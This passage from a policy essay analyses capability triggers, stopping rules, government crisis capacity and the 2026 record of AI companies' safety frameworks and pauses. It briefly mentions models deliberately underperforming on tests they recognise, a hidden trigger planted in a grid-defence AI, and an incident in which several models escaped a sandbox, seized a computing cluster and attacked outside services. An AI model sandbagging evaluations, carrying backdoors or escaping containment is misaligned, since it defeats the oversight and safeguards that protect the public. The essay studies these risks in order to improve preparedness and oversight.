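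The rule also limits the false alarms that come from checking the data repeatedly. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If they test a useless drug once, the risk of a false alarm is 5%. If they apply the same test at several points in a trial, the risk rises to about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Five tests on separate sets of patients would carry a higher risk, 1 − 0.95⁵ or about 23%, because they wouldn't overlap as looks in a trial do, where each includes all the patients from the earlier ones. Researchers who kept looking forever would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

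Stopping boundaries correct this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, which keeps the risk over the whole trial at 5%. The table shows the standard of evidence that two widely used boundaries require.

| Look | No correction | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
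| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Risk of a false alarm over the whole trial | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that reaches the end with a p-value of 0.03 has failed. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes early stopping very hard and leaves the final test almost unchanged. Many trials also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

Stopping boundaries control false alarms, but they do not make the estimates accurate. A trial is most likely to cross a boundary early when chance has pushed its results up, so trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it. Bassler and colleagues measured this in a 2010 review in JAMA, comparing 91 such trials with 424 that addressed the same questions and did not stop early. The relative risks in the stopped trials were on average 0.71 times those in the others. If a drug cut the risk of an illness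 by 20% in the other trials, the cut in the stopped trials would typically be 43%. The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because the trials that continued are partly those without a lucky start.

### Triggers tied to noisy AI evaluations

Suppose an AI company agrees to add costly safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. It tests each new model on 100 tasks. A model whose true success rate is 45% will score 50 or more about 18% of the time. If the company releases five models with the same ability and tests each on new tasks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will set off the trigger. False alarms build up faster here than in a medical trial because each test uses new data, while repeated analyses of a trial include the earlier data.

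The scores that set off the trigger will average about 52%, seven points above the true score, for the same reason that trials stopped early overestimate effects. A second test will then probably give a lower score, and people who want to go ahead will say that the first alarm meant nothing.

Medical practice suggests raising the threshold. In AI safety this has a serious drawback, because a higher threshold misses more dangerous models, and missing one is usually worse than adding safeguards to a harmless model. The table compares four designs. The false-alarm column covers five models with a true success rate of 45%, and the last column gives the chance of missing a model with a true rate of 55%.

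| Test design | At least one false alarm in five models | Chance of missing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, act at 50% | 64% | 13% |
| 100 tasks, act at 55% | 13% | 46% |
| 400 tasks, act at 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 100 tasks; if the score is 45% or more, 400 new tasks, act at 50% | 7% | 4% |

Raising the line to 55% removes most false alarms but misses almost half of the dangerous models. A larger test reduces both errors. The two-stage design in the last row does nearly as well and requires less testing when models are still far below the line, since few of them need the second test. The company has to write down both stages beforehand, including the size of the second test. Otherwise it could keep retesting until it got a score it liked, which is the problem of repeated looks in reverse.

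Adding tasks does not reduce every kind of error. If a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, 400 tasks will give the same wrong answer as 100, with more apparent precision. The method of analysis can also matter as much as the sample, as it did in METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Trial researchers limit the influence of such choices by setting their main outcome and analysis before they see any data. AI evaluators can do the same for one round of tests, but they will find it hard to keep the same test for years because models keep improving until the old tests are too easy.

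Each new model also tends to be more capable than the last, whereas a drug stays the same during a trial. If scores on the dangerous tasks rise by about five points per release, the model that set off a false alarm at 45% is one release away from a true alarm. The false alarm then makes the company adopt safeguards one release cycle early. This is a good reason to prefer sensitive triggers while capabilities are rising quickly.

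The case is weaker if the trigger calls for a pause, because a rival may gain from the delay, a risk that no participant in these experiments faced. False alarms could also affect how a company treats the next warning. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that wrongly dropping a promising project and wrongly keeping a failing one had different effects on how long managers persisted with the next project. A company worried about both problems could attach modest actions to the sensitive first test, such as tighter internal access and an outside review, and require the larger test before a pause.

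## General-purpose capacity and talent

A company that uses a two-stage test for dangerous abilities needs people who can build the second test at short notice and interpret its score. A government that wants to check the company's conclusion needs similar people and the legal power to see the results. Both are examples of general-purpose capacity, which its owner can easily redirect and which keeps most of its value when the threat model changes.

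Suppose three threat models are equally likely. A specialised team produces 100 units of value under its own threat model and 10 under each of the others, so it averages 40. A team of generalists produces 50 under all three. The generalists are the better choice unless the specialists' threat model has a probability above 44%. But if the specialists can retrain and then produce 60 under either of the other threat models, their average rises to 73. The numbers are invented, and the 73 depends on the specialists learning which threat model is right in time to retrain. The example suggests that funders should care more about how a team would change direction than about whether its present work sounds general.

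The table applies the two properties to five kinds of capacity.

| Kind of capacity | How its owner can redirect it | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in evaluating models | The same testers write tasks for a different danger, with help from a specialist | Models outgrow the tests or learn to recognise them |
| Trained researchers | They change agenda or employer and lose some months of progress | Their methods date, or they leave the field |
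| Experts on call with security clearances | The government assigns them to whatever crisis occurs | Clearances lapse, and employers may not release people in a crisis |
| Legal authority to obtain information | A regulator asks companies new questions | Definitions in the law stop matching the technology |
| Unspent money | A funder makes different grants | Projects and grantmakers are scarce, and other donors' money reduces its influence |

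Money looks like the most general of the five, but someone has to choose the grants, and only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide.

Sarma and colleagues divide investments by how much they depend on AI timelines. Some should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods unlike today's. For governments, these include technical expertise, evaluation skills and ways to track capability trends. For AI companies, they include safety research, and for research funders, better forecasting and measurement. Other policies make sense only on one timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements suit a short timeline, while waiting to see what happens to jobs suits a long one. Sarma and colleagues want decision makers to say openly which timeline such a policy depends on and to arrange to reassess it.

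This split is useful, but a project can be useful across timelines and still address only one threat model. Filters that block requests for help with biological weapons would be useful in 2030 or 2050 but would do nothing about a gradual loss of control. "Safety research" also covers several of the separate lines of work in the foundation's $10 million budget. A planner therefore has to check each investment against threat models as well as timelines.

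### The case for spending almost without limit

The most ambitious argument for government capacity comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They work at LawAI, a legal research institute, and base their strategy on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years.
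2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and prepare to regulate well later.

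Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give governments better information. Companies would publish what they safely can about their models and send more sensitive details to a government agency. A rule proposed under President Biden would have made companies report on safety tests and on how they protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required one email every few months from each of about five companies. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Auditors would later check whether companies follow their own safety policies. Employees who report serious dangers to the government would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic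 risks.

Governments would also test models themselves, support independent evaluators and hire more experts than their current work requires. They would set voluntary security standards for AI companies, because a government cannot control how a model is used once a foreign power has stolen it. Congress would not override state AI laws before deciding what federal rules should replace them.

Flexible definitions are the least obvious of the measures. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built one of the leading models on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, whereas an agency with the power to define which models were covered could have updated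 it much faster.

Winter and Bullock say that governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these measures. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, the 5% chance of some benefit would repay its cost a thousand times over. That requires a successful measure to be worth 20,000 times its cost, or $20 trillion for a measure that costs $1 billion. A measure that clearly reduced the risk of catastrophe might be worth that much, but one with only "some positive impact" might not. The argument also can't be used to rank measures, because it supports all of them equally.

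Governments can also find money more easily than the other two resources. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a campaign for one AI bill may displace another. Experts are scarce too, and hiring them may take them from other safety work. It is more convincing to claim only that present budgets are so small that cost is a poor reason to refuse most of these measures. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much as its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

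### Could governments misuse what they build?

An agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mostly let governments gather information, which is hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. The first point is persuasive for reporting, whistleblowing and model testing, where the likely harms are paperwork and leaked trade secrets. It is weaker for flexible definitions, because an agency that can redefine "frontier model" can decide which companies have to obey the rules. The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 was probably there to reassure small companies that the bill would not apply to them.

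Supervision is also a weak safeguard if legislatures rarely act. Winter and Bullock write that Congress has failed to pass significant AI legislation and that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. Granting a power that Congress cannot easily withdraw is itself a commitment, so the argument for keeping options open is partly an argument against granting it. Congress could give each power an expiry date, though a deadlocked Congress might then let useful powers lapse.

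Flexibility can also reduce the public's influence, for example if agencies may skip public consultation to act faster. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to strike a balance, but add that an unprepared government might later do something much less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a panic. This is plausible, but they offer no historical case in which preparation made a government's response milder. They also say that if a takeover happens, it will go better if the government has prepared. The same capacity could therefore make a takeover less likely or easier to carry out.

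They take the danger of concentrated power most seriously, so they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The same powers might be useful in a real emergency. They suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that some capacities, such as skill in testing models, protect citizens without giving the government much more power over them. That seems right for testing, but less so for a large staff of elite AI engineers, who could also build surveillance systems.

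### Experts on call

In a crisis, a government would need many more experts than it normally employs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in November 2025, examines whether the US government could bring in outside specialists within days or weeks. In one of the seven possible crises it describes, power grid operators suspect that a hostile country has planted a hidden trigger in the AI system that defends the grid against cyberattacks, but switching the system off would leave the grid exposed.

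The report found that CAISI, which one interviewee considered the leading government group for assessing AI, had slightly more than 20 staff. Most of the relevant experts work elsewhere, and each way of bringing them in has a gap:

- Even the fast hiring routes usually take three to six months. One lets an agency share salary costs with the expert's employer but excludes for-profit companies, where many of the experts work. Another admits consultants but forbids them to do work that regular employees already do.
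- A clearance for secret information usually takes several months. Clearance for the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more.
- People who are not US citizens cannot get a clearance, and most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad.
- Many experts own shares in AI companies, which creates a conflict of interest. Few would sell them for a few weeks of public service.
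- Few people know both AI and a second field such as biology or cybersecurity well. Specialists from the two fields cannot learn each other's language during a crisis.

Evaluation skill is only partly general, since a team that tests models for hacking ability may not know what a dangerous answer about biological viruses looks like.

The Institute makes six recommendations. The largest, and the only one it thinks might be enough by itself, is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would recruit experts from companies, universities and non-profit organisations and give them clearances in advance. They would keep their ordinary jobs, practise with federal agencies perhaps twice a year, and serve for up to 130 days a year when called. Their skills would stay current at no cost to the government. The Institute also recommends contracts arranged in advance, with clauses that let agencies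 redirect existing contractors in a crisis and retainers for experts who can start at once. The other four recommendations are a list of the experts each agency already has, new hiring powers, faster clearances and more staff who know how to recruit for AI jobs.

The corps would avoid the wait for clearances, but it depends on employers releasing their staff. The Institute acknowledges that a company may want to keep its best people during a crisis, when they are most valuable. The engineers who understand a failing model best may also work for the company that built it, which has the most to lose from an honest diagnosis. The government could reduce these problems by limiting the share of reservists from any one company and agreeing the terms of release before a crisis. Several company researchers told the Institute that they would be less willing to join a corps run by the Department of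 Homeland Security.

### Britain's influenza plans and a test of capabilities

Plans for one kind of crisis can fail even when they address the right broad category of threat. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the plans failed against COVID-19 because they did not anticipate a disease spread by people without symptoms. In the terms of assumption-based planning, the way the disease would spread was a load-bearing assumption.

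Mengesha and colleagues think governments are repeating the mistake with AI when they rank risks by likelihood and harm. Britain's detailed risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or rarer than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues propose asking instead which abilities a government would need across many kinds of crisis. Their August 2026 pilot covers four: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI.

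They chose three yes-or-no features for each class and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The features for loss of control were whether a few actors or many had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. If several scenarios fitted a combination, they took the most severe. They wanted varied scenarios because a carelessly chosen list can distort everything based on it. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier US list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism.

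A capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing deployed models. For each scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions about each capability, which the paper calls gates. They asked whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. They also rated each scenario's severity as national, globally catastrophic or existential (threatening humanity's survival or long-term future).

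To keep these judgments consistent, raters went through each scenario in chronological order and stopped at the first point where the need existed, a well-meaning government would recognise it, and the action could reach its target. The timing matters because an early response works better but is harder to improvise.

Of 65 capabilities, the team rated 13, each at most twice. It then ranked them under five rules that a government might adopt.

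| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps at least partly, and the response fails without it |
| Worst case | As for "no substitute", but only in existential scenarios |

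Getting the government's institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was "decisive only", under which containing deployed models came first, counting in 32% of scenarios, while getting institutions to act together counted in only 4%. Coordination therefore helps in most crises but rarely ends them. The worst-case ranking is not very informative because only seven scenarios were existential.

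If the stability across rules holds up, governments could start on coordination before agreeing how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis now and checking the government's contacts with AI companies and allied regulators, both of which would cost little.

### When one missing capability is enough to fail

The most worrying result is that at least one loss-of-control scenario required 12 of the 13 capabilities, so a gap in any one of the 12 would defeat the response. Biological scenarios required few. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each of the 12, it would have only a 28% chance of having them all. Building capacity gradually could therefore achieve almost nothing against loss of control while steadily improving the response to biological attacks. The raters also judged that governments could improvise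 much less against loss of control. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for hacking.

Existential scenarios added one group of capabilities that catastrophic ones did not, the ability to cut off computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Winter and Bullock propose measures that would help a government see such a crisis coming, but they deliberately leave out new emergency powers. A government that followed their advice would still need its legislature to grant it, possibly within days, the power to shut systems down.

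These findings are all provisional. The research team did the rating itself, without outside experts, and describes its rankings as tentative. The figure of 12 is the highest in any scenario, and the definition of a necessary capability is broad because it includes capabilities that other necessary measures depend on. The scenarios have equal weight, so a different list could produce a different ranking. The number of scenarios is also unclear, since eight for each class would make 32, but the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another. A larger study with many raters could change the order of the capabilities, but it would probably not change the finding that governments cannot improvise most of them, because that was true of 12 of the 13.

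The pilot's scenarios are also less varied than they look. Mengesha and colleagues preferred crises with a clear beginning or tangible harm, which largely excludes the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Reports about safety tests and stolen weights have a similar gap, because they would contain little information about how much of the economy depends on human decisions. Proposals for general-purpose capacity often cover only sudden crises. A government that took gradual loss of influence seriously would add economic statisticians and competition lawyers to its list of experts.

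### How many people work on AI safety?

By one estimate, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them on technical work, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a 2025 estimate of around 5,000 researchers at top AI companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) counted about 373 safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of their employees, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

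These counts omit people who work on safety only part of the time, and there are probably many of them. Of 954 AI safety papers from 2026 in one database, only 150 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. Many of the researchers who could strengthen the field may therefore already be working in universities and elsewhere and writing about AI safety.

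Most newcomers train through fellowships, which pay them to do a few months of supervised research or policy work. The best-known technical programme, MATS, received about 2,200 applications for some 120 places in summer 2026, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*. Across all programmes, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows were on course to finish in 2026, roughly twice as many people as were in the whole field a year earlier.

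Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, studied 647 people from nine fellowships and found that around 80% were working in AI safety. It seems unlikely that 80% of the 2026 fellows will also find such jobs, because the field would then gain 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than double in a year. Some fellows appear in the totals of several programmes, and 21.5% of the people in Clay's data had done more than one. Clay also judged quickly who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition, and included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Answers to MATS's own survey are similarly positive, but they came from 123 volunteers, who were probably the more successful fellows. It seems safer to treat 80% as an upper limit.

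The field may lack senior researchers who can supervise newcomers more than it lacks fellowships. Organisations struggle to find these supervisors, so they hire very selectively and look for people who can already work alone. AI development has a similar shortage. The head of Amazon's AGI research lab said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget to build a leading model. A programme that trains research managers could therefore add more capacity than another course for beginners.

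*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) examines a different source of talent, IT consultancies that each employ hundreds of thousands of people. It uses LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many of their staff can do machine-learning research, and a multi-day work trial to test their skills. Consultants are easy to redirect because they already move between clients, and funders could pay for them only when needed. But using them again requires senior people to define the work and recognise bad results.

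### How capacity loses its use

Skills can become outdated quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, so a person who can run today's tests is less useful than one who can invent new ones. They want funders to pay for a permanent evaluation service that keeps replacing its tests. As AI takes over tasks that used to go to junior researchers, organisations increasingly want experienced people who can choose problems and judge results. A funder who trains beginners to do routine experiments may be paying for skills that AI will soon supply cheaply. The reserve corps partly addresses this by leaving experts in jobs where they have to stay current, though few reservists would keep up with problems their employers ignore.

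Some people trained in safety go on to make AI more powerful. Clay estimates that about 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, one of 72 respondents described their work as advancing AI capabilities, but more than half of those invited did not reply. If Clay's figures are roughly right, about 17 fellows work in safety for each one in that group, and some of the group may do harmless work. The ratio is not conclusive, because nobody knows what these people would have done without the fellowship. But even if half of the safety workers would have entered the field anyway, and all 30 of the others owe their jobs to the training, the ratio would still be almost nine to one. This is therefore a fairly weak objection to training the average fellow, although a single exceptional researcher might speed up AI development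 enough to outweigh many ordinary ones. Programmes could learn more by comparing the careers of fellows with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Building capacity can also become a way to avoid decisions. Politicians who disagree about AI can all support more evaluation and expertise, since neither commits them to anything. Winter and Bullock want governments to act once the need for regulation becomes clear, but they do not say what evidence would make it clear. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which identifies what a government should be able to do but not when it should invest in capabilities that only some futures require. Even agreement on capacity may not lead to action. Winter and Bullock report that almost nobody publicly opposes more testing, yet Congress has treated bills to establish it as gestures.

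A capable evaluation team might produce excellent reports on a dangerous model while its government debates whether the model is dangerous enough to matter. An agency or funder can reduce this risk by specifying which decision each piece of capacity it pays for will inform, and who will make that decision.

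## What happened to triggers that AI companies set in advance

Several AI companies have tried to decide in advance how they will respond to particular test results. They publish documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that center on if-then commitments. If a model gains a stated capability, the company promises to have stated safeguards in place, or else to delay release or further development. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of these commitments are still voluntary. The frameworks are the largest record of what happens to preset triggers in AI, and Anthropic's record goes back furthest.

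### What a good trigger looks like

By December 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks, but none of them had explained how it chose its thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed five conditions that a good trigger should meet:

- The capability belongs to a plausible threat model, so that a widely used model with this ability and no special safeguards would add to the risks society already faces.
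- The safeguards are hard to build. If a company can remove a risk cheaply, it should do so at once and does not need a trigger.
- Without the safeguards, the damage could be very large. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide a "limit eval", meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice.
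- The capability might appear fairly soon.

For biological weapons, a limit eval might ask the model to coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be no use to a real attacker, but no practical test would be left to show this. Karnofsky thinks the company should then assume that the danger is real and act on it. The company can also run simpler tests of skills needed to pass the limit eval. If the model fails one, the company can be fairly confident that the model is below the threshold.

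The thresholds of the time were much vaguer. Google's threshold was a model "significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and OpenAI's was "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. The companies mostly tested for these abilities with fairly easy questions. Those tests were adequate while models failed them, but Karnofsky warned that once models passed, the vague wording would leave a lot of room for argument.

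One of Karnofsky's six proposed triggers was the ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research itself. It fits the fourth condition badly. A tester can watch an amateur follow a model's instructions, but can't find out whether AI progress has doubled by testing the model. Someone has to measure a whole company's output over many months and decide what to compare it with. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold in 2026 was mostly about that measurement.

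### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. The table shows the main changes to the policy since then.

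| Version | What Anthropic promised or changed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if capabilities outrun the required safeguards |
| October 2024 | Separate thresholds for help with weapons and for automated AI research, with required safeguards for each |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI research instead of one, and a new one for help to state weapons programmes |
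| May 2025 | Security at the third level no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause alone; regular public risk reports, a safety roadmap, and recommendations for the whole industry |
| July 2026 | The threshold for faster AI progress applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling that AI plausibly caused |

The commitment worked as intended in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, so it released the model with the third level's safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. The company had known for 20 months that it would need filters and stronger security at about this point, and both were in place on the day of release. If-then commitments are useful mainly because they make companies start work that takes a long time before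 they are certain to need it.

The same episode also shows how a company can change a requirement it set in advance. Anthropic narrowed the security requirement eight days before the release. It may have had good reasons, since defending model weights against a determined employee is very hard, but it changed the rule just as complying was about to become a burden.

The safeguards also needed closer monitoring than the threshold did. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse had gone eleven months with a gap that no one at the company noticed. Anthropic then raised its estimate of that risk for the earlier period. A company that tests every new model for dangerous abilities, but tests the promised safeguards less often, can keep its promise on paper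 for most of a year while those safeguards are incomplete.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but the company already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A trigger that binds only when rivals are also bound gives outsiders much less to rely on. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic would "pace" its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He adds that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

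### The threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic has redefined its trigger for accelerated research more than once. In October 2024 it defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one year, measured by growth in effective training compute, which combines more computing power with better methods. It estimated average growth from 2018 to 2024 at about 35 times a year, so the threshold was growth of roughly 1,000 times (35 × 35) in one year. By July 2026, according to Cotra's summary of the policy, the measure was overall capability. To meet the trigger, Anthropic had to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI had to be a plausible cause.

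Anthropic had run out of easier ways to judge the risk from automated research. Its reports had relied partly on tests of whether models could do research tasks, but by August models had reached top scores on the best of these tests. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic had also surveyed its staff about how they used the models. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

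Anthropic's public report in August described a significant gain in research speed from AI, though less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR later read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic reported being below two when its estimate was too close to two for the difference to be meaningful.

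Anthropic then made three statements about the threshold within about a week. In a revised prospectus in early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the accompanying documentation that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On November 10 it declared that the company had met it. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, because the documentation is about one model and the declaration is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

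### METR's two reports

METR published both its reports on November 5, between the first and second of those statements. For the main report, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

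According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure for well-specified tasks were nearer 1.3 or 3, so the estimate is too uncertain to show whether progress is above or below a threshold of 2. The figure for all developers' models together is lower, at 1.4, which may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

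Lorica adds that METR is confident that extra computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to progress speeding up further over the next year. It is less certain that AI caused the acceleration. METR's figure of about 80% is a guess about the present, and it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and may not apply to messier work. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, without most of these qualifications.

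METR's other report found it plausible that the July 15 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's declaration came 118 days after July 15. If AI progress at the company was twice as fast as before, that delay was equivalent to about eight months of progress at the earlier rate.

Cotra concluded from METR's report and the text of the policy that Anthropic had crossed the threshold before it said so. This is hard to settle because the policy uses the word "expect." Acting on expectations gives a company more warning time than waiting for measurements, which helps when a trigger is as slow to measure as this one. But outsiders cannot check what a company expects. Anthropic could have declared the threshold met in August under the same wording, and it could probably have waited until 2027.

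### Google's different finding

Google DeepMind looked at the same question in October 2026 and reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

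The two companies may be in different positions, but their answers are hard to compare because each used its own index and its own idea of normal progress. Soon after Google gave its answer, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview published on November 29, The News International reported. Epoch AI, which runs the public index, had seen no recent speed-up across the industry as of August, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

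Companies that share a trigger would need to measure it the same way, with one baseline and one rule for deciding how much of the change is due to AI. At present, a company could adopt Anthropic's threshold, progress just as fast, and honestly report that it had not reached the threshold.

### The pauses of 2026

Five times in the second half of 2026, a leading AI company stopped or held back some of its work, or announced that it would. None of these measures seems to have followed from a capability threshold in a published framework.

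| Measure | What prompted it | Preset condition or fresh judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks (announced August 18) | Announced about a month after OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox | Fresh judgement |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (September 20 to October 1) | A research model gained limited internet access | Fresh judgement after an incident |
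| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January | Leaders wanted time to improve security and alignment | Fresh judgement |
| Anthropic stops general release of new frontier models | Its misuse filters are not good enough | Fresh judgement, with a condition for resuming |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | An experiment | Fresh judgement that creates a rule for later models |

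According to IFP, in the July incident behind OpenAI's difficulties, several copies of unreleased models worked together to escape their sandbox, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI partly suspended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Axios reported the pause under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, which suggests that the existing rules had not covered the situation.

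OpenAI used its experience to set rules for next time. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Someone still has to give the halt order, so the system's speed will matter little if that decision takes a week.

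Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the other three measures on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared its threshold met, and that declaration may well have influenced the delay. But the policy did not specify a six-week delay, and Amodei chose the length. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone and had told investors that it would slow down only with others, yet it slowed down alone within weeks of publishing its prospectus. In this case, discretion led to more caution than the written commitment required.

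Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is probably this small in good part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so new methods found in December can go into the model that starts training in January. The delay was meant to give the company's security and alignment staff more time, and the estimate does not cover what they do with it.

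The 14-day wait is small too, but it is closer to a true preset trigger than anything else in the table. A new model triggers it, nobody has to interpret a score, and outsiders could check it from dated records. If Anthropic made a new frontier model every three months, its researchers would spend about 15% of the time working with the previous model instead of the latest one. The wait gives safety staff a regular interval to look for problems before the new model starts helping to build its successor.

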